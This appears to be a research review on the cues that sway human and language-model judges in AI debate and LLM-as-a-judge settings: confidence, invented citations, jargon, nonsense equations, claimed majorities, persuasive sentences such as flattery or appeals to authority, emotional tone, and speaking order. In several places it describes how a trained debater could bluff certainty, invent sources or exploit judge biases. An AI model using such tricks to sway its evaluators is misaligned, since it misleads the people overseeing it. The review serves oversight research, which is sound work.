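Confidence should mislead less when speakers have learned to match it to their knowledge. Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989) cite an experiment in which people recalled details of a text and rated how sure they were. Each person's confidence correlated with their accuracy, at 0.48 on average. Smith and colleagues doubted that this result would apply to eyewitnesses, who see stressful events and testify under pressure.

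Police lineups show how a witness can become more confident without becoming more accurate. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe a witness who hesitantly picks out a suspect, hears from an officer that the choice was clearly right, and sounds more certain when asked again. At trial, the jury sees an honest witness who is sure but wrong. The first, hesitant statement was useful evidence, but the later confidence came from the officer and added no information about who committed the crime.

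Rewriting a debate so that both debaters sound equally sure keeps false confidence from swaying the judge, but it also removes any useful information in the debaters' confidence. Suppose one debater sounds clearly surer in 40 of 100 debates, and a judge who ignores confidence is right 65% of the time, including in those 40. That judge gets 26 of the 40 right. If the debaters are well calibrated, the surer one might be right in 32 of them, so a judge who sides with the surer debater in those debates would be right 71% of the time overall. Making both debaters sound equally sure would remove that 6-point gain.

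Now suppose the debaters have learned that sounding certain wins, and the surer one is right in only 20 of the 40 debates. A judge who sides with the surer debater is then right in 59 of all 100 debates, and removing the confidence cue would raise accuracy by 6 points. If f is the share of debates in which one side sounds surer, r the rate at which that side is right, and a the judge's accuracy in those debates without the cue, following confidence changes accuracy by f × (r − a). It helps only if the surer side is right more often than the judge would be alone. It therefore helps weak judges most, but they are also the least able to tell when a debater is bluffing.

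In many experiments, researchers assign each debater an answer to defend. Both debaters then have the same reason to sound sure, so a judge learns little about which answer is correct from how certain each one sounds. Confidence in particular claims could still help if, as Irving and colleagues proposed, debaters had to put a probability on each claim and lost points for overstating it. Without such a penalty, a system that learns only from verdicts has no reason to hedge a weak claim unless its opponent can expose it.

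## Do citations, jargon and equations earn unearned trust?

Citing a paper, naming an expert or writing an equation lets a debater borrow credibility from people the judge already trusts, whereas sounding sure relies on the debater's own. A real reference lets someone check a claim, and an equation can state it precisely. But a debater can attach either to an empty argument, and a judge who doesn't know the subject may not be able to tell that it's empty.

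### Brain scans and nonsense equations

In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested whether irrelevant neuroscience makes a bad explanation more satisfying. They gave people explanations of findings such as the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation attributed this to people's trouble taking the point of view of someone who knows less, while the bad one only restated the finding. Some versions of each also said that brain scans link the effect to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge, which does not explain why anyone overestimates.

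*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarizes an experiment in which Weisberg's team asked 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts to rate explanations with and without neuroscience. All three groups rated good explanations above bad ones. Adding neuroscience raised the ratings of bad explanations among novices and students, but not among experts, who found good explanations less satisfying when they contained it.

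These samples were small, but larger studies have also found the effect. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild but reliable effect on laypeople. In their own online study, 430 participants rated up to four explanations each, and including neuroscience raised ratings mostly among those with less expertise.

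Väth and colleagues' classroom results are less clear. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding the neuroscience sentence barely changed the average rating of the bad explanation (−0.04 without it, 0.07 with it) but lowered that of the good one from 0.83 to 0.28. The students may have noticed that the sentence was irrelevant. The ratings cover only this one phenomenon and varied a lot from year to year, and the researchers fitted no statistical model to them.

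A follow-up by Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins is closer to debate because people had to choose between a good and a bad explanation. According to *Idea Technology and Ideology*, they usually chose the good one, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience. An honest debater could therefore cancel the advantage by adding irrelevant neuroscience too, but this would fill the debate with material that doesn't help anyone judge it.

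The same follow-up tested what makes the added sentence attractive. According to the review *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom*, the effect did not depend on the explanation's length or technical vocabulary, and any mention of the brain was enough to produce it. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* reports that people also prefer explanations that give a phenomenon an empty label. The appearance of a deeper account seems to impress them, so replacing technical terms with plain ones might not remove the effect.

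Equations can work in a similar way. In *The Nonsense Math Effect*, Kimmo Eriksson (2012) asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of research from two published abstracts, one in anthropology and one in sociology. He had added a sentence to one of them containing an equation from an unrelated paper, which made no sense there. Participants tended to rate that abstract higher. Those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine did not show the effect, perhaps because they were less in awe of mathematics. But with only 200 participants split across fields, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect in that group.

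The evidence on charts is weaker. Tal and Wansink (2014), in *Blinded with Science*, reported that people believed more strongly in a drug when its description included a simple graph or a chemical formula. They argued that people find these elements persuasive because they associate them with science. Dragicevic and Jansen (2018), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, repeated the graph experiment four times with a total of 623 participants. The chart made the text no more persuasive, and sometimes less. It did help people understand how well the drug worked, though probably only slightly. A chart that repeats the numbers in the text can make them easier to grasp, so it is a poor example of a cue without content.

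### Why jargon can backfire

Jargon can suggest expertise, but it also makes a text harder to read. In Oppenheimer's experiments, readers thought less of authors who used needlessly complex words. Readers who don't understand a claim may also be slow to accept it. Whether jargon helps a debater depends on which effect is stronger, and this may vary with how much the judge knows.

Jargon can help a dishonest debater even if it annoys the judge. In the earlier formula, L = we − c, the judge's leaning toward the correct answer depends on w, the share of the evidence the judge takes in. Suppose the evidence has strength 2 and the judge takes in 90% of it, so the leaning is 1.8. The debater with the wrong answer then hides the flaw in technical terms. The judge now takes in only 30% of the evidence but also trusts this debater less, which adds 0.2. The leaning falls to 0.8, so the judge still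 picks the correct answer but is much easier to sway. An opponent can counter this by restating the claim in plain words, if the word limit allows.

Inflated language does not seem to sway the newest language-model judges. In one question from the CALM benchmark, a visitor walks to the far side of a zoo to see storks. The better answer is that the visit takes her extra walking time, and the worse one makes the same point but describes the walk as "an elongated duration of ambulation". The 2026 language models that Lukassen and colleagues tested chose the better answer in 94% to 98% of the mathematics and science pairs. Many of the worse answers in that set are slangy or muddled, so the figure does not isolate the effect of jargon.

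Zhou and colleagues tested false precision by adding numbers and technical terms to the worse answer. In their example, the worse answer claims that 0.110 is "0.20 greater than" 0.90. The change reversed 1.4% of Kimi K2's correct verdicts, 1.7% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, 5.6% of o4-mini's and 10% of DeepSeek-R1's. Claude's 1.7% is about 5 verdicts out of 287, which could be chance.

Older models and models trained to judge did much worse. The change reversed 46% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct verdicts, 69% of Prometheus's and 75% of Auto-J's. The rates for the seven reward models ranged from 8% to 38%, so training on some of them could teach a system to include impressive numbers whether or not they are correct. As in the other tests, the strongest judges may have ignored the added detail or disliked it.

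### From trusting citations to punishing them

Studies in 2024 usually found that citations sway language models. That year, Chen and colleagues found in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* that fake references swayed both human and model judges. Ye and colleagues adopted Chen's three kinds of reference (a book, a web page and a quotation from a famous person) for CALM.

When Lukassen and colleagues repeated the test in October 2026, the effect had reversed. They had GPT-4-Turbo invent new citations of the same three kinds for 150 pairs of answers, then added them to the worse answer and the better one in turn. The table shows how often each judge chose the better answer and, in the last column, the verdict shift calculated from these figures. A negative shift means the judge avoided the answer with the citation.

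| Judge | No citation | Citation on worse answer | Citation on better answer | Verdict shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59% | 47% | 65% | +9 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 75% | 48% | −13.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59% | 94% | 27% | −33.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71% | 90% | 35% | −27.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 87% | 35% | −26 |
| Median 2026 language model | 67% | 89% | 31% | −29 |
| Jev (typed decision model) | 72% | 85% | 42% | −21.5 |
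| Clef Flash (typed decision model) | 61% | 66% | 57% | −4.5 |
| Median typed decision model | 66% | 81% | 41% | −20 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only judge that rewarded citations. The others avoided them, and the 2026 language models did so more strongly than most of the typed decision models. GPT-4o, from 2024, also avoided them, so the change seems to have begun before the 2026 models, though two older judges are too few to date it.

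Accuracy can hide this effect. If citations appeared equally often on the better and the worse answer, GPT-6.1 Sol would be right about 60% of the time, almost the same as with no citations, but citing a source would turn about a third of all verdicts against a debater. If honest debaters cite more often, accuracy also falls. For example, if the citation were on the correct side in four debates out of five, and the median 2026 language model treated these citations as it treated the invented ones, it would be right only about 43% of the time, worse than chance.

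Quotations from famous people had the largest effect. A quotation on the better answer changed 35 of 100 verdicts by the median typed model, compared with 24 for a book citation and 22 for a web address. The 2026 language models changed 41 of 100 verdicts in response to quotations, 40 in response to books and 31 in response to web addresses.

Zhou and colleagues' results are compatible with this reversal. Their test always put the citation on the worse answer. The citation overturned 28% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct verdicts, but only 3% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 6% of o4-mini's and Kimi K2's. A judge that distrusted citations would have a low rate, as would one that ignored them.

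Xu and colleagues found that adding a citation hardly changed the average score given by Llama-3.1-8B, which scored one answer at a time. A citation raised the score by 0.21 points on medical research questions and lowered it by 0.16 on social reasoning puzzles, but these differences are small, since the researchers warn against reading anything into gaps below 0.15. The penalty for text marked "citation needed" varied more, at 1.25 points on medical questions but only 0.41 on school mathematics, where answers have little need for references. This looks more like a reasonable expectation about where sources belong than a fixed reaction to the words.

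### Is it a mistake to distrust a citation?

The citations in Lukassen and colleagues' test deserved distrust because the sources did not exist. A judge that notices a made-up reference has found a false statement and can fairly mark the answer down. The judges were told to consider accuracy and to ignore length, order and names, but they were not told to ignore citations.

Some of the references also look wrong at a glance, like the Mandela quotation about young birds. An invented book cited for the same answer has "topic:" in the middle of its entry, left over from the template that GPT-4-Turbo filled in. An invented web address ends in "find=nest-leaving.html". A judge might reject references like these but still accept a normal citation for a surprising claim.

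In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o scored answers to 50 questions on a scale from 1 to 10. Adding an incorrect or irrelevant reference lowered the average score from 9.12 to 3.94, about as much as adding a factual error, which lowered it to 4.00. Padding the answers lowered it only to 8.78. GPT-4o therefore seems to have treated a bad reference as a mistake in the answer.

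The result is hard to rely on, however. Gao and colleagues say they kept an altered answer only if a GPT-4o judge still scored it 9 or higher. Answers that passed this filter should not average 3.94 when the same model scores them again, unless the prompts differed greatly or the filter failed for this cue.

Distrusting citations is a mistake if the judge also distrusts real sources. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't show whether judges do this, because it contains no real citations. A better test would add three kinds of reference to the same answer, namely a real source that supports the claim, a real source that doesn't, and an invented one in the same format. A sound judge would favor the first and mark down the other two, while a judge biased against citations would mark down all three. The test would also need both obscure and well-known sources, because a language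 model may recognize a famous paper from its training data but be unable to tell a real obscure paper from an invented one.

A judge that can't tell real from invented references might still gain from distrusting them all. The gain would be f × (r − a), the earlier formula for confidence, where f is now the share of debates in which only one side cites a source, r is the rate at which the other side is right, and a is the judge's accuracy in those debates when it ignores citations. If a is 67%, the accuracy of the median 2026 language model, distrust helps only if r is higher than 67%. This could happen if debaters with weak cases invented references and debaters with strong cases rarely needed any. It seems unlikely when software verifies the quotations, as in the debates of Michael and colleagues.

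Because of this reversal, a debater trained on verdicts from GPT-3.5 Turbo would learn to invent sources, while one trained on verdicts from GPT-6.1 Sol might learn to leave out real ones. Leaving out real sources would deprive the judge of claims that someone could check, even though it sounds more honest than inventing them.

### Claimed majorities and famous names

Most judges distrusted invented citations, but many still followed a claimed majority. Lukassen and colleagues added a sentence after the two answers saying that 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of people preferred the worse one. Its effect met their threshold for a bias in five of the eight typed models and in none of the 2026 language models. The contrast was sharpest between Qwen3.8-27B, which changed 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, and two typed models built on it, Perplexity Decider and Clef, which changed 26 and 27.

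Moving from a language model to a typed model seems to have made the claim more influential, but the design can't show why. One possible reason is that typed models don't write an explanation, so they can't reject the claim in words. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in one published reply, writing that "Popularity is not a measure of accuracy", but over the whole test the claim still increased the share of Sonnet's verdicts for the favored answer by 8 points.

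Judges also changed more verdicts when the claimed majority was larger. The median typed model changed 13 verdicts in 100 when the claim was 60% and 20 when it was 90%, including changes by chance. The median 2026 language model went from 7 to 11. We would expect this pattern from a judge that treats the claim as evidence. A real survey in which 90% of people preferred an answer would be some evidence about that answer, but it is a mistake to believe a survey that nobody has shown to exist.

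The claim may have been more believable because it came after both answers, where it could pass for a note from whoever set the task. A debater would have to make the claim about their own answer, and the judge would know they had a reason to lie. Zhou and colleagues also put the claim outside the answers, and it reversed 20% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts and 23% of Kimi K2's, far more than citations did. But they had not filtered these pairs, so more of them were probably close calls.

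Famous model names had less effect. Lukassen and colleagues replaced "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" with real model names, giving the worse answer a strong recent name, such as Claude Opus 5.5, and the better one an old name, such as Llama-2-7B. Two small typed models, Kev and Tev1, each moved 13 points toward the famous name, but the median typed model moved only 3 points and the median 2026 language model 1 point. The judges were told not to favor names, which may have reduced the effect.

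The names changed 10 in 100 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts beyond what chance would explain, but the changes went in both directions, so the net shift toward the famous name was only 1 point.

A model's name, if accurate, is fair evidence because stronger models are right more often, but it doesn't help a judge choose between two copies of the same model in a debate. Similarly, if both debaters are AI systems, neither is a professor, so claiming to be one should count against the debater who does so.

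### Persuasive phrases in wrong solutions

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested cues inside the answer, where a debater would have to put them, whereas the experiments on majorities and names put the cue outside it. GPT-4o wrote solutions to questions from six mathematics benchmarks, up to 100 from each, with deliberate errors in the arithmetic, reasoning or notation. People checked that each solution had a coherent line of reasoning. A language-model judge then scored its correctness from 0 to 5, with and without an added persuasive sentence.

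The sentences used seven techniques. The table's first two numerical columns cover four judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two sizes of Qwen 2.5) on six benchmarks, for a total of 24 cases per technique. The last column is the larger Qwen model's average over the six benchmarks, calculated from its published scores.

| Technique | What the sentence says | Cases in which the score rose | Average rise in those cases | Average change, Qwen 2.5 72B |
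|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The judge has supported this kind of reasoning before | 22 of 24 | 3.55% | +4.0% |
| Authority | A mathematics expert has validated the solution | 18 | 2.49% | +0.9% |
| Reciprocity | The writer made an effort and trusts that it will count | 23 | 2.34% | +2.6% |
| Identity | A model that values logic will naturally agree | 20 | 2.33% | +1.1% |
| Majority | About 93% of people agree with the solution | 11 | 1.41% | −0.4% |
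| Flattery | The judge has the expertise to see the merit | 16 | 1.21% | +0.9% |
| Pity | The writer worked in difficult circumstances | 7 | 0.89% | −1.7% |

Hwang and colleagues averaged only the cases in which the score rose, so the average rises overstate the techniques' effect. Pity appears to add almost 1%, but it raised the score in only 7 of 24 cases and lowered the larger Qwen model's score on all six benchmarks.

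Hwang and colleagues compared each altered solution with the original, so some of the change could come from adding any sentence at all. But the consistency and pity sentences moved the larger Qwen model's judgments in opposite directions, so the wording must matter too.

Reminding the judge of its supposed past verdicts worked better than appealing to an expert or a majority, the two appeals closest to the cues in the other experiments, even though the judge had no past verdicts. The larger Qwen model was no more robust than the 14-billion-parameter version. The reminder raised the larger model's scores by 4.0% on average and the smaller model's by 2.4%. GPT-4o was the most robust of the 14 judges that Hwang and colleagues tested, with its scores rising by at most 4.2%.

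These percentages are relative to the original score, so the changes in marks are small. The largest rise, 8%, moved GPT-3.5 Turbo's average on one benchmark from 3.88 to 4.19 out of 5. A more serious problem is that the judges gave these wrong solutions high marks even without the persuasive sentence, typically about 3.5 out of 5 from both Qwen models. The sentence adds only about 0.1 to that. A solution with a single slip may deserve some credit, but a judge that gives a wrong solution 3.5 has either missed the error or given it little weight.

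Even a bias this small can decide a close comparison. Hwang and colleagues report that the sentences also influenced judges choosing between two solutions, and that combining several techniques strengthened the effect. Warning the judge in its prompt only partly reduced the bias. In a debate, it may be safer to delete these sentences before the judge reads them. Unlike length or tone, a claim that an expert has approved the solution is separate from the mathematics, so a filter could remove it and leave the argument intact.

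## Does emotional tone change a verdict?

Emotional tone had the largest effect in the twelve tests of model judges by Lukassen and colleagues (2026). The tone test was the only one in which all 15 judges met the threshold for a bias, and nearly all of them turned sharply against the emotional answer. Tone is also harder to remove than an appeal to pity or a claim of expert approval. Those usually sit in their own sentences, which a filter could delete, but anger or cheerfulness can run through a whole argument, so removing it means rewriting the text.

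### Results by judge

The test used 150 questions from CALM's fact-related set, with 50 from each of two collections of mathematics problems and 50 from a collection of school science questions. Each question has two correct solutions, one clearer than the other. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote each solution four times, in a cheerful, a sad, an angry and a fearful tone. The table shows how often each judge chose the clearer solution, averaged over the four tones. It also shows the verdict shift calculated from these figures, which is negative when the judge avoided the emotional solution.

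| Judge | No added tone | Tone on worse answer | Tone on better answer | Verdict shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87% | 82% | 71% | −5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 99% | 38% | −30.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 98% | 18% | −40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 98% | 42% | −28 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98% | 99% | 38% | −30.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 99% | 27% | −36 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 99% | 30% | −34.5 |
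| Jev (typed) | 100% | 100% | 27% | −36.5 |
| Kev (typed) | 99% | 100% | 22% | −39 |
| Tev1 (typed) | 99% | 100% | 47% | −26.5 |
| Solar Decide (typed) | 96% | 98% | 49% | −24.5 |
| D1 (typed) | 100% | 100% | 30% | −35 |
| Perplexity Decider (typed) | 100% | 100% | 41% | −29.5 |
| Clef (typed) | 100% | 100% | 42% | −29 |
| Clef Flash (typed) | 91% | 97% | 46% | −25.5 |

The median typed decision model's rate of choosing the better answer fell from 99% to 42% when that answer was worded emotionally, and the median 2026 language model's rate fell from 97% to 30%. If emotional wording appeared equally often on the better and worse answers, that language model would choose the better one about 65% of the time.

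Newer language models were no less swayed by tone than older ones. GPT-4o, from 2024, lost 61 points, and the five models from 2026 lost between 55 and 77. Those five models had almost stopped reacting to answer order, but that progress did not carry over to tone. GPT-3.5 Turbo reacted least. It lost 16 points when the better answer was emotional, but it also chose the worse answer slightly more often when that answer was emotional, so it did not consistently penalize emotion.

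The excess for this test is 24 to 39 in 100 for the typed models and 29 to 38 in 100 for the 2026 language models. These figures are much smaller than the drops in the table because they average over tests with emotion on the better answer and tests with emotion on the worse one. Emotion on the worse answer changed almost nothing, so the effect on the better answer is about twice the reported excess.

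### Results by tone

Judges penalized all four tones. The table covers cases where the better answer had the tone. The last column shows how much the rewrite changed the probability that the median typed model gave that answer.

| Tone of the better answer | Verdicts changed, median typed model | Verdicts changed, median 2026 language model | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 33% | 44% | −0.29 |
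| Angry | 62% | 80% | −0.47 |
| Sad | 69% | 75% | −0.56 |
| Fearful | 73% | 76% | −0.58 |

Cheerfulness did the least harm, but it still changed between 30% and 55% of each 2026 language model's verdicts, while anger changed between 77% and 91%. When the emotional tone was in the worse answer, it never changed more than about 2% of a median judge's verdicts and never raised that answer's probability. If the judges had liked emotion, they would have moved toward the worse answer.

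In another test on the same kind of question, GPT-4-Turbo replaced the reasoning of the better answer with nonsense, such as dividing the price of a book by the number of unicorn horns in a fairy tale, and left the final result alone. This lowered the median typed model's probability for the answer by 0.83. The drop from a fearful tone was about 70% as large.

Lukassen and colleagues also asked the typed models six questions, one for each criterion in the judging instructions. Averaged over the models and both placements, emotional tone lowered an answer's probability of winning by 0.26 on helpfulness, 0.25 on accuracy and 0.14 on creativity. A grader may reasonably find a frightened or angry solution less helpful. The drop in accuracy is harder to explain, because the rewriter had instructions to keep the content. Either the models formed one overall impression and applied it to every criterion,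 or the rewrites damaged the mathematics while changing the tone.

### How much of the effect is tone?

The rewrites may also have made the solutions less clear, so nobody knows how much of this effect comes from emotion itself. Lukassen and colleagues say that measuring this would require rewrites that change the tone but not the clarity.

The published angry example suggests that the loss of clarity can be small. It still gives the blue car's price as $100, the red car's as $40 less, or $60, and the total as $160. But it is also rude and chatty, and many of the worse solutions are chatty too, so the rewrite may have removed the feature that made the better solution better.

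If emotion had only erased the better solution's advantage, judges would have picked each solution about half the time. But all except GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the better solution less than half the time, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose it in 18% of cases. Those judges must have judged the emotional solution to be worse, either because they penalize emotion or because the rewrite made the solution even less clear than the muddled one.

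The judges also tended to rule against the same rewrites. When a rewrite changed one 2026 language model's verdict, it changed another's 81% of the time, compared with 10% when the first model's verdict stayed the same. This could be because those rewrites damaged clarity or because they were angrier, since GPT-4-Turbo probably did not make every answer equally angry.

Milder rewrites had almost no effect in another experiment. When Xu and colleagues added emotional words to answers, Llama-3.1-8B lowered its scores by 0.07 points out of 10 on average. The drop ranged from 0.04 to 0.11 across the nine benchmarks and was 0.04 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that Lukassen and colleagues also used. People had rated the rewritten answers as equal in quality to the originals.

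The two results differ in several ways, so they do not show that clarity explains the larger effect. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, another weak judge, also reacted little to tone. Llama also scored one answer at a time, whereas in a comparison a small loss can decide the verdict. If two solutions deserve 9.0 and 8.9, taking 0.2 points off the better one reverses their order. But close calls cannot explain every reversal, because an emotional tone on the better answer reversed about half the verdicts that typed models had given with a probability above 0.9.

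### Do any judges reward emotion?

Zhou and colleagues tested the opposite placement. In 397 pairs of answers, they added emotional wording to the worse answer and toned down such wording in the better one. In their example, the worse answer calls it "wonderful and exciting" that 0.11 is greater than 0.9.

| Judge | Correct verdicts that became wrong |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.5% |
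| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 8.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.3% |
| Selene | 20.6% |
| JudgeLM | 23.9% |
| Auto-J | 32.7% |
| Prometheus | 51.4% |
| Seven reward models | 4.7% to 14.9% |

The strongest judges rarely moved toward the emotional answer. Kimi K2's 3% is about 10 of 332 verdicts, which could be chance. This agrees with the finding that emotional tone does not help the worse answer. But judges that penalize emotion would also look robust in this test.

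Emotional tone changed half of Prometheus's correct verdicts, so some judges do seem to reward emotion. But the published example pairs a cheerful answer with a better one that begins with "Regrettably", so a judge that penalizes gloomy wording would change its verdict in the same direction as one that rewards cheerful wording. The seven reward models reacted less to emotion than to formatting, so training a system on them would probably lead it to add headings before it became more enthusiastic.

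### An experiment that would isolate tone

The simplest way to test whether emotional tone changes a verdict is to add a sentence before a worked answer and leave the answer itself unchanged. A researcher could compare an emotional sentence, such as "I'm terrified of getting this wrong", with a neutral one of the same length, such as "The solution to this problem is below". Any difference in verdicts would then come from the added sentence, not from a less readable solution.

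One sentence may convey less emotion than a full rewrite, so the researcher would also need rewrites like those GPT-4-Turbo produced. Readers who had not seen the originals could rate the clarity of each version and answer a question about its steps. Any drop in the judge's accuracy on the rewrites that readers found as clear as the originals would be a better estimate of the effect of tone. Suppose a judge chooses the better answer 97% of the time with neutral wording, 30% across all the emotional rewrites, and 75% across the clear ones. Tone would then account for about 22 points among the clear rewrites, and lost clarity would probably account for much of the remaining drop across all the rewrites.

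The same readers should also act as judges. Lukassen and colleagues did not show their pairs to people, so we can't tell whether the models overreacted or shared an ordinary human dislike of mathematics answers written in a contemptuous or panicked tone. Finally, some pairs should include a wrong answer, to show whether a judge would choose a calm wrong answer over a correct one that sounds frightened.

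### Emotion and human judges

Fear usually makes a message somewhat more persuasive to people. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 127 articles covering 27,372 participants and found that frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behavior by 0.29 standard deviations on average. At that size, a randomly chosen person who saw the frightening message would be more favorable than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 58% of the time. The effect was larger when the message also told people they could do something about the danger.

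The human result goes in the opposite direction from the model judges' result, but the two measure different things. A typical fear appeal warns people about a risk to themselves and recommends a response. It often frightens them by describing how severe or likely the harm is, so it adds claims as well as emotion. The rewrites of mathematics solutions were meant to add emotion without adding claims. The human figure therefore doesn't show that a frightened tone alone persuades people.

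People may also like warmth in answers from AI systems, but the evidence has a similar weakness. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions Posted to a Public Social Media Forum*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) had health professionals compare doctors' and ChatGPT's replies to 195 questions. The evaluators preferred ChatGPT's reply in 79% of evaluations, and rated 45% of its replies as empathetic, compared with 5% of the doctors'. ChatGPT's replies also averaged 211 words to the doctors' 52 and differed in content, so the preference may have had little to do with warmth.

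### From mathematics to policy

Emotion in a mathematics answer is no evidence of whether the answer is right, so a judge can safely ignore it. The judge also has some reason to mark the answer down if the emotion makes it harder to read. But in a dispute over whether to evacuate a town below a damaged dam, fear may be a reasonable response to the evidence, and a calm tone may understate the danger. Emotional wording can also express what a speaker values, which is part of what a policy debate is about. A judge that penalizes such wording could favor the side with less at stake.

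We cannot tell from the model results whether judges would do this, because all 150 questions in the 2026 tone test have a definite answer. Lukassen and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to questions without one, where judgments may depend more on tone and style. Xu and colleagues' milder rewrites offer weak evidence that subject matter makes little difference. Emotional words lowered scores by 0.06 on social reasoning puzzles and by 0.04 on questions about stereotypes, compared with 0.04 on school mathematics, and these differences are too small to distinguish from chance. But the judge was one small model, and these questions also have set answers.

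Emotional tone is also harder for a dishonest debater to exploit than a cue that judges reward. If judges penalize emotion, each debater can avoid the penalty by staying calm, and neither can impose it on the other. Quotation may be an exception. In a debate about a short story, the honest side may need to quote a furious or terrified character, and these tests did not examine whether judges penalize debaters for quoted emotion.

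## Does it matter who speaks first?

A debater can drop an emotional tone that the judge dislikes, but the protocol decides when the debater speaks. Order can matter in three arrangements. In pairwise judging, a language model reads two finished answers, one after the other. Neither answer mentions the other, so a researcher can swap them without changing a word. In a sequential debate, the debaters take turns, so the second speaker in each round has already read the opponent's speech from that round. The second speaker therefore gets one more chance to reply, and nobody answers its last speech. In a simultaneous debate, both debaters write at the same time and have seen only the earlier rounds. The judge still reads one speech before the other, but neither debater has seen more than its opponent.

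Position bias is a preference for a text because of where it appears. It can occur in all three arrangements, but the second speaker knows more than the first only in a sequential debate. A judge who favors the second speaker there may be biased or may be responding to a better reply.

### Primacy and recency in people

Psychologists call an advantage for the first message a primacy effect and an advantage for the last one a recency effect. Miller and Campbell (1959), in *Recency and Primacy in Persuasion as a Function of the Timing of Speeches and Measurements*, showed that timing can produce either. They gave people edited transcripts of a damages trial, with each side's case in its own block. People received the two blocks either back to back or a week apart, and gave their opinion either immediately after the second block or a week later.

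When a week separated the blocks presenting the two sides and people gave their opinion immediately after the second, the second block had the advantage. When the blocks came back to back and people gave their opinion a week later, the first block had the advantage. The other two combinations showed no clear effect. The recency effect occurs because people forget quickly at first and more slowly later. A judge who heard one side a week ago and the other just now remembers the recent side far better. After another week, both memories have faded, and the first side may keep a small advantage because it shaped the judge's view of the case.

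A debate judge usually reads every speech in one sitting and decides at once, which is one of the combinations that showed no clear effect. But the amount of thought also matters. Haugtvedt and Wegener (1994), in *Message Order Effects in Persuasion*, found that people who had reason to think carefully about two opposing messages were influenced more by the first, while people who thought little were influenced more by the last. Their explanation is that careful readers form a firm opinion from the first message and use it to argue against the second, while readers who think less have no firm opinion to defend.

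Asking a judge to concentrate may therefore replace a recency effect with a primacy effect instead of removing the influence of order. Which effect appears may also depend on layout. Petty, Tormala and colleagues (2001), in *Motivation to Think and Order Effects in Persuasion*, found that careful thought favored the first side when each side's information came in a separate block, but the last side when all the information came in one continuous stream. A debate in short alternating turns lies somewhere between the two, so these experiments do not give a firm prediction for it.

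### Position bias in model judges

Early language-model judges strongly favored the first answer they were shown. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 questions twice to produce pairs of similar answers, then showed each pair to a judge in both orders. Claude-v1 favored whichever answer came first in 75% of pairs, GPT-3.5 in 50% and GPT-4 in 30%.

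Position bias can be strong enough to decide which model looks better. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reported that changing the order of the answers let Vicuna-13B, a small open model, beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions, with ChatGPT as the judge. A larger study by Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that the bias varied between judges and tasks, and that it depended strongly on the difference in quality between the two answers but much less on their length. This agrees with the finding that cues mostly change close verdicts.

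By October 2026, order bias had nearly disappeared from ordinary language models. When Lukassen and colleagues swapped the two answers in 439 pairs, the five 2026 models changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance. Of the two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, one changed 37 and the other 21. All eight typed decision models still met the threshold for a bias. Jev changed 8 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, and Tev1, the most affected, changed 24, despite the instruction to ignore the order.

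As with claimed majorities, the bias seems to return when developers turn an ordinary language model into a typed one, and the design of Lukassen and colleagues' study can't show why.

These counts are larger than the corresponding verdict shifts. A judge that changes its verdict after a swap has picked the same place twice. If it picks the first place both times in 20% of pairs and the second place both times in 4%, the swap changes 24% of verdicts, but moving an answer from second place to first raises its chance of winning by only 16 points. Measured from the midpoint, as for the other cues, the shift is 8 points. In general, the shift is at most half the share of changed verdicts, so an excess of 6 in 100 means a shift of roughly 3 points or less.

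### Does the last word win a sequential debate?

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compared sequential and simultaneous debates on 145 questions with no agreed answer. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Four language models debated each other in all six pairings, with each side giving three speeches of about 200 words. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

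Each pairing had 290 sequential debates, and each model opened half of them. If order made no difference, the second debater would win about 145. In five of the six pairings it won significantly more, which requires at least about 163 wins, or 56%. The exception was GPT-o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the most one-sided pairing, in which GPT-o3 won 76% of debates regardless of order.

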